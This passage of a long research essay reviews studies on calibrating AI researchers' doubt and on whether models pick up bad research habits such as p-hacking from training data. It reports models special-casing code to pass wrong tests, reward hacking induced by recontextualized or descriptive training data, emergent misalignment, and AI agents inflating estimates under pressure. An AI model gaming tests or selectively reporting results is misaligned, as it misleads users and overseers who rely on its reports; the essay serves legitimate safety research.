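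Kim and colleagues argue that a doubt helps only if the model writes it down, because a language model builds each new word on the text so far. This claim is a little too strong, since later steps can also draw on the model's internal calculations for earlier words. But writing down a doubt clearly can help. When the team interrupted wrong solutions and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", which gave no hint of where the mistake was, about 15 percent of them then reached the right answer. Simply restarting from the same point worked less well, and almost never worked when the solution was 90 percent complete.

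The fine-tuning experiment lacked a useful comparison, a model fine-tuned on 800 of its own ordinary solutions. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), a companion paper from the same group, includes such a comparison. Fine-tuning the smaller DeepSeek model on ordinary correct solutions lowered its average AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 percent. Fine-tuning it on confident solutions, which it had written with the answer in view, cut the score to 20.2 percent. It also cut the model's score on MATH500, a broader and easier test, from 92.2 to 65.5 percent.

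Fine-tuning by itself was therefore not the problem. But the confident solutions were about a sixth as long as the ordinary ones, so the model may have done worse because it learned to stop early. In a separate experiment, penalising ten words that express doubt during reinforcement learning also made answers shorter and scores lower, although the damage was smaller.

Other researchers have removed such words with little loss in performance. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making a model less likely to use words such as "wait" and "maybe" while answering shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens each and hardly affected accuracy on MATH500. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a similar method that shortened reasoning while keeping performance acceptable.

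These results conflict less than they seem to. Blocking a word while a model answers doesn't change its training, so the model can still express the same doubt in another way. Kim and colleagues saw this when they blocked words of doubt in two DeepSeek models, whose performance dropped by around 10 percent. Fine-tuning on hundreds of confident solutions, however, can weaken a model's habit of expressing doubt.

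The habit is also quick to teach. Training on another set of 800 solutions, which used "Wait" an average of 77 times each, improved some models' AIME scores by up to 2.6 times but made other models considerably worse. The models that improved had already assigned a reasonable probability to words such as "Wait" before the training. Fine-tuning models on a small collection of notebooks might likewise teach some to use the doubts and merely disrupt others.

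### Writing with the answer in view

The confident solutions came from a version of self-distillation, a training method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as the correct solution, and the student learns to imitate the teacher without seeing that information.

Kim and colleagues measured how much access to the solution changed the teacher model's writing on 100 difficult problems. The model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens without the solution, including 182.5 words of doubt, and 1,873 tokens with it, including 8.8 words of doubt. The rate fell from 14 words of doubt per thousand tokens to fewer than 5, so the writing became more confident as well as shorter.

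A scientist writing a paper already knows the result, and so is in a similar position to this teacher. A model that imitates the paper learns to write as if the result were known, but an AI researcher in the middle of a project doesn't have the result yet. A notebook entry written before the result came in would match that situation better. This is an argument by analogy, and the experiments with mathematics don't show that it holds for laboratory records.

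The effect also depends on the task. In chemistry, self-distillation made answers shorter and better. The 2,400 chemistry questions covered only six main types, and the test used the same types. In mathematics, models trained by self-distillation learned quickly from up to 128 problems but began to fall behind those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning at 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model can do without most of its doubts on familiar problems but needs them on varied or new ones. Routine laboratory work may be more like the chemistry questions, and original research more like the competition problems.

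Self-distillation can also raise the confidence a model states. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had two models state their confidence in answers to science questions and in tasks that involved software tools. Two forms of self-distillation raised the average stated confidence in all eight comparisons.

Self-distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On science questions, Qwen3-8B began with an average confidence of 90 percent and an accuracy of 31 percent. One form of self-distillation raised these to 97 and 49 percent, and the other to about 94 and 81 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as trapping models in overconfidence. The models were usually still much too confident after the training, but less so than before it.

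The cause that Zhang and colleagues identify is still real. A teacher that can see the solution is right to be almost certain, but the student can't see it and shouldn't copy that certainty. Their remedy keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its stated confidence with the student's own success rate. For example, if the student solves a problem in three of eight attempts, it learns to state 37.5 percent confidence. On the science questions, this left Qwen3-8B underconfident by 12 points with one method and 3 with the other. The remedy works best where answers can be checked, and checking them is often the difficult part of research.

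### Doubtful words and accurate probabilities

A model can write "wait" and "maybe" often without being well calibrated. Kim and colleagues studied doubts that reasoning models expressed about their work when no error had appeared. On average, only 24.4 percent of these doubts were about reasoning that was wrong. The doubts can still be useful because they prompt the model to check its work.

Probabilities are easier to test than words. The Brier score takes the difference between each stated probability *p* and the outcome θ, which is 1 if the hypothesis was right and 0 if it was wrong. It squares these differences and averages them:

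Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − θ)²

Lower is better. The table shows three imaginary forecasters judging four hypotheses, of which two are true and two are false.

| Forecaster | Probability for each true hypothesis | Probability for each false hypothesis | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Forecaster B ranks both true hypotheses above both false ones, while A can't tell them apart. B still scores worse than A because B's probabilities are far too low.

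The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the probability he or she really believes. If a hypothesis has a 70 percent chance of being true, saying 0.7 gives an expected score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 both have an expected score of 0.25, so the rule penalises both exaggerating and hedging. Verbal hedging has no such penalty, because a scientist who writes "may" in front of every claim can never be wrong.

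### Judging biological evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score to test how models weigh experimental results. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 hypotheses in three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants go with which human traits. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses are supported, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

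The frontier models resembled forecaster B. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the supported one the higher probability about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-sol about 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But their Brier scores, 0.277 and 0.288, were worse than the score from assigning every hypothesis a probability of 50 percent.

Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because their probabilities were too low on average. A model can be underconfident in this sense and still make confident errors, such as giving a true hypothesis a 5 percent chance.

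Low probabilities may also have been more reasonable than the scores suggest. In the full drug dataset, only about 9 percent of the measurements show a significant effect, and the cells need the gene in about 10 percent of the pairs of genes and cancer cell lines. A biologist who knew this, but didn't know that half of the benchmark's answers were positive, would give low probabilities too. Claude Opus 5 did much better on genetic variants, scoring 0.20, and the catalogue behind those questions consists mostly of positive findings. Telling the models to start from 50 percent improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so the low rate of positive results is probably not the whole explanation.

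The team then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to make better judgements. For two versions, the reward for stating a probability *p* was

reward = 1 − (*p* − θ)²

which is highest when the Brier score is lowest. A third version produced a probability directly instead of writing one, and trained on a different proper scoring rule. The team calls the resulting models Ibis0. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.177 to 0.207, while the original model scored 0.334 without a reasoning trace and 0.297 with one.

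The version of Ibis0 that wrote only a probability improved most clearly in calibration. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the hypotheses were supported fell from 31 percentage points to 3. The version that reasoned first was about equally well calibrated but ranked the hypotheses less well. A model can therefore learn to state well-calibrated probabilities without expressing doubt in words.

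Training also changed how much one new result affected the model's beliefs. When the original model answered without reasoning, it changed its beliefs about eight times too much, measured in log-odds. At that rate, a result that should raise a probability from 50 to 55 percent would raise it to about 82 percent. The version of Ibis0 that wrote only a number changed its beliefs by close to the right amount. An agent can apparently ignore evidence in one kind of task, as the agents studied by Ríos-García and colleagues often did, and overreact to it in another.

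### What carried over to a new field

To see whether these skills generalize, Igoe and colleagues trained the third version on two areas and tested it on the one left out. They split the improvement in the Brier score into two parts, one for calibration and one for how well the model separates supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

| Area left out of training | Calibration gain kept | Separation gain kept | Brier score |
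|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Genes cancer cells need | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
| Genetic variants | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

Most of the calibration gain carried over, but almost none of the skill in telling good hypotheses from bad ones did. In two of the three areas, the model still scored worse than it would have if it had always predicted 50 percent.

All three areas had the same balance of supported and unsupported hypotheses, so even the model's success with calibration may come from learning to move its answers towards 50 percent, rather than learning when evidence is weak. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found that a simple mathematical adjustment to the original probabilities, fitted to known outcomes, came close to Ibis0's calibration. Testing a trained model in a field where only 10 percent of hypotheses are true would show whether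 it had learned more than this shift towards 50 percent.

Good probabilities didn't automatically lead to good choices either. When the team asked Ibis0 which experiment to run next, it chose no better than other models. But when a program used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate how much information each experiment was likely to provide, the first experiment it picked provided about 2.5 times as much as the best choice by a frontier model.

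### What notebooks could teach about doubt

Scientists can be good judges of what they don't know. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts predicted the results of experiments and rated how feasible each prediction was. They were right on 5 percent of the questions they rated least feasible and 80 percent of those they rated most feasible. The models in the study lacked this ability. The experts presumably developed it by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong.

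Notebooks record some of what scientists noticed before they became doubtful, such as a drifting baseline, and how they qualified what they wrote. A model could learn from them to limit a doubt to one reading instead of the whole experiment, for example by writing "the second reading may be unreliable" instead of a vague "more research is needed".

But ordinary training on notebooks would reward a model for predicting the scientist's next word. The usual training loss, −log *p*, is also a strictly proper scoring rule, so the model learns how likely a scientist is to write "not sure", whether or not the scientist has good reason to be unsure. If the scientist doubts mainly the readings that contradict a favourite theory, as Millikan sometimes did, the model can learn to do the same.

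Later notebook pages could correct some of this because they sometimes show whether a doubt was justified. If a scientist writes "probably contaminated" about 50 samples, tests 20 of them, and finds that 14 were contaminated, a developer could use those 20 results to train a model with a Brier reward. The model would learn to say about 70 percent for similar samples.

If the scientist threw away the other 30 samples untested, nobody learns their outcome, as with the refused loans that D'Amour described. The scientist could have been right about from 14 to 44 of the 50 samples (28 to 88 percent). To find out how much a model should trust the doubt, someone would have to test some of the discarded samples.

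## Can a model learn bad research habits from work that ends honestly?

Suppose a plant biologist writes this page in her notebook:

> **14 May. Cress under blue light, 80 seedlings.** Comparing root length with controls gave p = 0.21. Leaving out the tray by the door gave p = 0.12, using growth rate instead of length gave p = 0.34, and using only the second week gave p = 0.03. I could write up only the second week, and nobody would ask about the rest. But we hadn't planned to analyze week two alone, so all four results go in the paper and we call it inconclusive.

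She decided to report all four tests, which was right because a single p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence after that many (the usual threshold of 0.05, divided by four, is 0.0125). A developer choosing notebook pages to train an AI researcher would probably keep this one. But a model could learn several things from it, possibly more than one at once.

| What the model might learn | What it would do with its own messy dataset |
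|---|---|
| The honest ending | Report every analysis |
| The habit of considering the shortcut | Think more often of reporting only the best result, and sometimes do it |
| A description of how researchers behave | Act as it expects a researcher to act |
| A rule of genre | List every analysis in its notebook and only one in its paper |

Ordinary training gives no extra weight to the ending. On this page the temptation is 14 words long and the refusal is 18, so the model trains nearly as much on writing the temptation as on writing the refusal.

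That can matter a good deal. If a model takes the shortcut only after thinking of it, then

P(cheats) = P(considers the shortcut) × P(takes it, having considered it)

Suppose a model considers the shortcut in 10 percent of projects and takes it in half of those, so it cheats in 5 percent of projects. After training on many pages like the biologist's, it considers the shortcut in 60 percent of projects and takes it in only a fifth of those. It now rejects the shortcut more often when it considers it, but it cheats in 12 percent of projects. To cheat no more often than before, it would have to reject the shortcut about 92 percent of the time.

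The same pages could improve a worse model. Suppose a model already considered the shortcut in 90 percent of projects and took it in 60 percent of those, so it cheated in 54 percent of projects. If training on the pages raised the first figure to 95 percent but cut the second to 20 percent, the model would cheat in only 19 percent. I made up all these numbers, but an experiment with programming problems produced a similar pattern.

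### Honest code written under a dishonest prompt

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) tried to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest solutions. They used simple programming problems that came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only by treating those numbers as a special case, which the team counted as cheating.

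First they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to solve the problems and pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution". It cheated 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, and used another model to remove any cheating that remained. They then checked by hand and caught two or three cheats the other model had missed. This left 146 examples, each with a reasoning trace and an honest program.

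They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. One kept the prompt that encouraged cheating. The other left it out, so the model learned to give the same answers to an ordinary request. The team calls this second method recontextualization, meaning the model writes an answer under one prompt and trains on it under another.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt cheated less than before training. The model trained without the prompt cheated significantly more, even though every program it had learned from was honest.

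The reasoning traces offer a likely explanation. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it could add a condition to get round the wrong test if required, but would start with the correct logic, which is fairly close to the biologist's page. In another trace, about the largest of three numbers, it wrote that it would return the first number in certain cases to fit the tests. It then wrote an ordinary, correct function, but not because it had decided to be honest.

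Most of the traces were less suspicious than these. Of ten that the team picked at random, seven looked innocent and one was borderline.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. After training without the prompt, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, cheated less. This fits the arithmetic above if the examples taught a model both to think about cheating and to write honest code. Every model still cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

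Training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest solutions with it, but this comparison is less impressive than it sounds. A model that sees the prompt next to every dishonest solution can learn to cheat only when told to, which is a weaker lesson than learning to cheat in general. Cheating rose the most when the team trained on dishonest solutions without the prompt.

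The experiment used a small training set and covered only one kind of programming task, plus a multiple-choice version of it. It also didn't include training on the programs with the reasoning removed, which would have been the most useful comparison. If cheating still rose after that training, the reasoning couldn't be the whole cause.

When the team left the prompt alone, honest examples made the model more honest. Changing the prompt is an odd thing to do, but human notebooks may resemble the version without the prompt. The biologist may have a supervisor who wants a paper by June and a contract that depends on it. None of that is on the page, so a model trained on her notebook would see the thoughts that the pressure produced without seeing the pressure, and it could learn to think that way even when it is under no pressure. This is only an analogy, and nobody has tested it.

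### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The reasoning might not be the only thing that carried the habit. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

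1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a prompt telling it to love cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example which animal is its favourite.

The student then names cats more often than it did before. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the researchers filtered visible references to the trait out of the teacher's answers, then trained each student on 10,000 examples. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises an explanation in which the teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed nudge to the model's internal calculations, leaving slight statistical traces in whatever it writes. The student learns a similar nudge by imitating that writing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal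 Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Recontextualization raised cheating in all of them compared with ordinary training, so the effect probably wasn't purely subliminal. The increase was largest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may still have contributed.

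In later comments, Azarbal says researchers still haven't separated the two causes. Another team had filtered suspicious reasoning more strictly, which reduced the transfer of bad behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Azarbal suggests having a different model rewrite all the reasoning, to see whether the answers alone still transfer any bad behaviour. Even that might not separate the causes, since much of any subliminal signal could be in the reasoning too.

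This is mostly reassuring for human notebooks, because a biologist doesn't share a starting point with a language model, so her pages shouldn't carry this kind of signal. The risk comes from records that models write, such as those in *Scientist World* or the invented deliberations that Xu and colleagues generated. If an AI researcher that tends to p-hack produced thousands of notebook pages, and a developer removed every page with visible p-hacking, a student built on the same model might still pick up the tendency from the remaining pages. Nobody has shown this for p-hacking, which is a much more complex trait than a preference for cats.

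The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, pretraining on generated notebooks would carry less of this risk than fine-tuning on them with LoRA.

Habits can also spread through plainly visible text. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models learned to mention creatures such as goblins. OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and several models ended up in a state where they kept bringing up creatures. Anyone reading the outputs could see the goblins, so the transfer wasn't subliminal.

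### Reading about cheating

Training on descriptions of how models behave might also change a model's conduct. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about fictional worlds, one in which Claude always exploits flaws in its reward when it gets the chance and one in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking, but neither contains an example of a model doing it.

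The team continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, where exaggerating its features counted as reward hacking. The table shows how often two of the models cheated.

| Model | Before | After reading that Claude cheats | After reading that Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
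| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model in a separate series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |

The results were less consistent in other models. One large model didn't cheat more after reading that Claude cheats, and the team couldn't explain why. The smallest model didn't cheat less after reading that Claude never cheats.

The models' reasoning changed more than their behaviour. Before training, the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5 percent of responses. This rose to 7.3 percent after training on documents saying that Claude cheats, and to 2.2 percent after training on documents saying that Claude never does. Some of the documents about an honest Claude included the argument that following the user's wishes is the best way to get a high reward, which may have led the model to reason about reward more often. Frequent explanations in a notebook of why p-hacking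 is wrong might similarly lead a model to reason about p-hacking more often.

Later training removed the worst effects. Hu and colleagues put the Haiku models through several versions of the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, which were already very rare, fell to zero or nearly zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1 to 1.5 percent, in one version. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every version, though some were small enough to be due to chance.

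In a further experiment, the team took models that showed very little reward-seeking reasoning after fine-tuning and trained them in a setting that rewarded cheating. They all learned to cheat more, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often. The documents had a lasting effect that ordinary tests didn't reveal.

These documents were far more direct than a notebook. They came to about 150 million tokens on a single theme, and the models were trained on them three times at the end of pretraining. They were also about Claude, whereas the biologist's page is about a biologist. Whether a model treats that page as a description of itself may depend on how people later use the model, since a prompt such as "you are an experienced plant scientist" encourages it to identify with the biologist.

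Good examples can have a much larger effect than bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the training text about AI. They then asked each model thousands of questions that described a situation and offered one good and one bad action.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices on questions with matching documents | Bad choices on other questions |
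|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 percent of the training data. Those about well-behaved AI explained why the AI had avoided a shortcut, so they described the shortcut and rejected it, as the biologist's page did. Models trained on them made far fewer bad choices.

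This test and the programming experiment measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A question that offers a good and a bad action shows the model the shortcut, so it measures how often the model takes a shortcut it has considered, but not whether the model now thinks of shortcuts more often. In the programming experiment, Azarbal and colleagues left the model to think of cheating by itself, so the cheating rate depended on both how often it thought of cheating and how often it then cheated. Their traces also rarely explained why cheating would be wrong, and a model might learn better habits from a notebook page that did.

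### Learning from people who did cheat

Many notebooks won't end as well as the biologist's. If a scientist reports only the second week, a model may learn to do the same, and it might also pick up wider bad habits. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also started giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

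*School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues made the same year, produces emergent misalignment with examples of reward hacking, which is closer to p-hacking than insecure code is. A control dataset of very similar examples without cheating didn't make models misbehave more broadly. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the finding with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They also got some emergent misalignment from examples that were merely odd, such as an answer naming out-of-tune recorder solos as a favourite kind of music, so the examples don't have to be harmful to cause it.

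How far a habit spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. After fine-tuning on some of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models exploited unfamiliar loopholes more often. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models got significantly better at exploiting unfamiliar loopholes only when explicitly asked to cheat. The same notebooks could therefore be fairly harmless to one developer's model and damaging to another's.

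Nobody appears to have trained a model on records of human p-hacking and measured what it did afterwards. The evidence comes mostly from code, invented documents and examples written for the purpose. A program that returns 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 is plainly wrong, but each of the biologist's four analyses was defensible by itself, and the only dishonest step would have been to report one without the others. A model might therefore find p-hacking harder to recognise as cheating. That could limit how far the habit spreads into other bad conduct, but it could also make the habit harder for later training to remove.

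### Deleting or labelling the bad passages

The obvious remedy is to delete the bad passages. A developer could cut the two sentences on the biologist's page about the temptation to leave out the other results. The page would then show only the four analyses and the decision to report them all.

The experiments give this some support, since removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining text lowered the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 percent. But Tice and colleagues used a crude filter that flagged more than 9 percent of the text and removed good and neutral discussion along with the bad. Adding good examples worked much better, and doing both was about as effective as adding good examples alone.

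Deleting examples of bad conduct also keeps a model from learning what it looks like. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this with toxic language. Models that had seen more of it in pretraining were better at recognising it. They also wrote more of it at first, but later training could suppress it more easily. Too much toxic text seemed to reverse that advantage. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after identical later training, the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one that had read only ordinary web text. An AI researcher that reviews papers needs to recognise p-hacking, so a developer might not want to remove every example of it.

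Deleting every notebook page on which a scientist p-hacked would have another drawback. The remaining record would contain no p-hacking, and its pages would come from a selected set of projects, presumably including those whose first analysis happened to work.

Developers could instead keep the passages and label them. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a program inserts a warning marker at random points in text it has classed as unsafe, so that markers make up about 5 percent of the passage. The model learns to associate the marker with that kind of text. When it later writes an answer, the software can steer away from continuations that make the marker likely to come next. A marker for selective reporting could work in the same way if somebody could identify the passages reliably. That would be hard, because a page with the entry "second week only: p = 0.03" looks the same whether or not the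 paper included the other three results.

A written label may do less than a developer expects. The forum post *gabeorosan's shortform* describes fine-tuning a model on false documents with various warnings attached. The model mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false, but it believed the claims less if a credible expert denied them or if the document was attributed to a known fiction writer. These small experiments were about facts rather than conduct, but they suggest that "the following is bad practice" may be a poor label for a p-hacked page, and that a note from the lab's statistician explaining what went wrong might work better. Some notebooks probably already contain such notes.

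### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a stranger remedy, but it has more evidence behind it. Developers add an instruction to the training examples, telling the model to show the behaviour they don't want it to learn. They remove the instruction when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. The instruction can account for the Spanish, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

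The training loss makes this a little more precise. When a model gives the next word a probability *p*, training pushes up that word's score by an amount proportional to

1 − *p*

If the model would almost never answer in Spanish, *p* might be 0.01 for the first Spanish word, and the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises *p* to 0.90, the push is only 0.10, about a tenth as strong. The model has little left to learn because the instruction already made the word likely. This calculation leaves out how the change spreads through the rest of the model, and Tan and colleagues say there is still no full explanation.

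The method also worked on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or odd tastes in art, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had trained on. A general instruction about malice might therefore stop p-hacked notebook pages from making a model broadly dishonest without stopping it from p-hacking. To prevent that as well, the instruction would probably have to name p-hacking.

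Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, did name the behaviour in the training instructions. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by returning the expected answer to one test. When the training instruction asked for code that works "only" on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than when it was trained without an instruction. Two of the four instructions they tried left it better at solving problems than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one about not using the programming language C#, were much less effective, so changing the prompt between training and use wasn't enough by itself.

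In another experiment, they trained a model on Reddit replies by real people that were both persuasive and toxic, and asked it during training to write something mean or harassing. Four of the five instructions they tried made the model less toxic than a comparison method that only added a safety instruction after training, and those that worked also made it slightly more persuasive. Reddit arguments are very different from laboratory notes, but these replies combined useful skills with bad conduct, and the model learned more of the skills than of the bad conduct.

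The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In a test of flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. They recommend choosing instructions that strongly bring out the bad behaviour before training. In four of their five tests, how strongly an instruction did so predicted how well it would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, so they could not be compared this way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that many inoculation instructions fail to bring out the behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

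For the biologist's page, the developer could use the instruction "Consider reporting only the significant result", which fits better than an instruction to p-hack, because she didn't p-hack. It would account for the temptation and leave her refusal as the surprising part, which is the part a model should learn. Nobody has tried this, and a page on which the scientist gave in would need a different instruction. Choosing the wrong instruction might do little harm, though. When Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation to examples with no bad behaviour, performance on the tasks didn't fall significantly, although one model became worse at following instructions.

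Training a model once on documents explaining that shortcuts in training are acceptable would be simpler than saying so in every later prompt. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried this with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Llama 3.3 70B seemed to accept the idea, defending it in debates and approving of its own cheating. But when Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on programming problems, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 on tests of misalignment across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. An inoculation prompt during the reinforcement learning did prevent the damage.

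Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break a connection the model had already made between cheating and being bad. When they used documents to create a new connection instead, the documents did shape what the model learned later. A developer who asked the model what it thought would have missed this difference, since the documents seemed to have worked both times. Inoculation prompts have better support, but they don't always work either. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from them in another set of models.

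### Candid in the notebook, polished in the paper

Inoculation works by tying a bad habit to a particular setting. This helps if the setting never comes up again, but a model could learn the rule of genre in the same way.

Models can learn to behave differently under different headings. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to answer in capitals when its prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when it was called Bob. Notebooks and papers differ far more than those two prompts do. Notebooks have dates, fragments and crossings-out, and papers have abstracts. A model trained on both would easily distinguish them. If the failed analyses appear mainly in the notebooks, the model will predict the next word better by including them in notebooks and omitting them from papers.

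A model can learn bad research habits even when every scientist it learns from is honest. Papers are short, and many leave out trial runs for good reasons. But a model that learns only that failures are usually left out of papers won't be able to distinguish harmless omissions from harmful ones.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests how such a rule could escape notice. It examines three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in good examples, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each could produce a model that behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the bad training examples. The second remedy had looked especially promising because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had found that a small number of correct answers, even from a different field, was enough to suppress the problem.

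The cues can be slight. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tied bad behaviour to an invented word for a kind of quarantine. The model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 under an ordinary prompt to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine. Telling the model that it was *not* in the special environment often set off the behaviour too. A partial explanation, from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), is that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had under the inoculation prompt.

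*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares standard inoculation with a more selective kind. Models given the selective kind showed less of the unwanted trait in all 36 comparisons, although three of the differences could have been due to chance. That helps with accidental cues, but an AI researcher would encounter the original cues every day. If a developer attached the p-hacking in old notebooks to an instruction about analysing experimental data, later users would probably give the model much the same instruction.

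Testing for the rule of genre would take fairly little work. Researchers could give a model a dataset, set no limit on the number of analyses, and ask for both a notebook entry and a paper. The software would keep its own log of the analyses. A model that ran 20, listed all 20 in its notebook and mentioned one in its paper would have learned to report fully in notebooks but not in papers. If the hypothesis is right, adding notebooks to a model's training data would make its notebooks more complete but do little for its papers, so someone who checked only the notebooks would conclude that the training had worked.

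A developer might address this by training on matched pairs of notebooks and papers, choosing projects where the paper accounts for every analysis in the notebook. Registered Reports would be a natural source because their authors have less to gain by leaving anything out, but those authors would also need to share their notebooks. The developer would want some pairs in which the paper openly reports a disappointing result, because a project where the first analysis worked gives the model no practice at reporting analyses that didn't.

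## How do today's AI researchers behave when results disappoint?

A scientist who gets a disappointing result can report it, look for an analysis that gives a better one, or make something up. Several teams have put AI researchers in this position, either by giving them data with no clear effect or by setting tasks that nobody could finish honestly. Their experiments show how models behave after training on the published literature followed by a great deal of further training, but it is much harder to tell from them which part of the training is responsible.

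### Requests for a significant result

Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four political science papers with null or nearly null results. They ran 640 sessions, combining two ways of describing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. If they divided the sessions evenly, each of the 64 combinations of agent, paper, description and pressure had ten.

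Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that two AI agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts. When the prompt openly asked for a significant result, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. The strongest prompt described the same kind of search as a way of reporting uncertainty, and the agents then systematically tried different versions of the analysis and inflated their estimates.

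The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open. An agent studying existing records must decide which cases to include and what to control for, so it has more possible analyses to search through than it would in a randomised experiment, which may need little more than a comparison of two averages.

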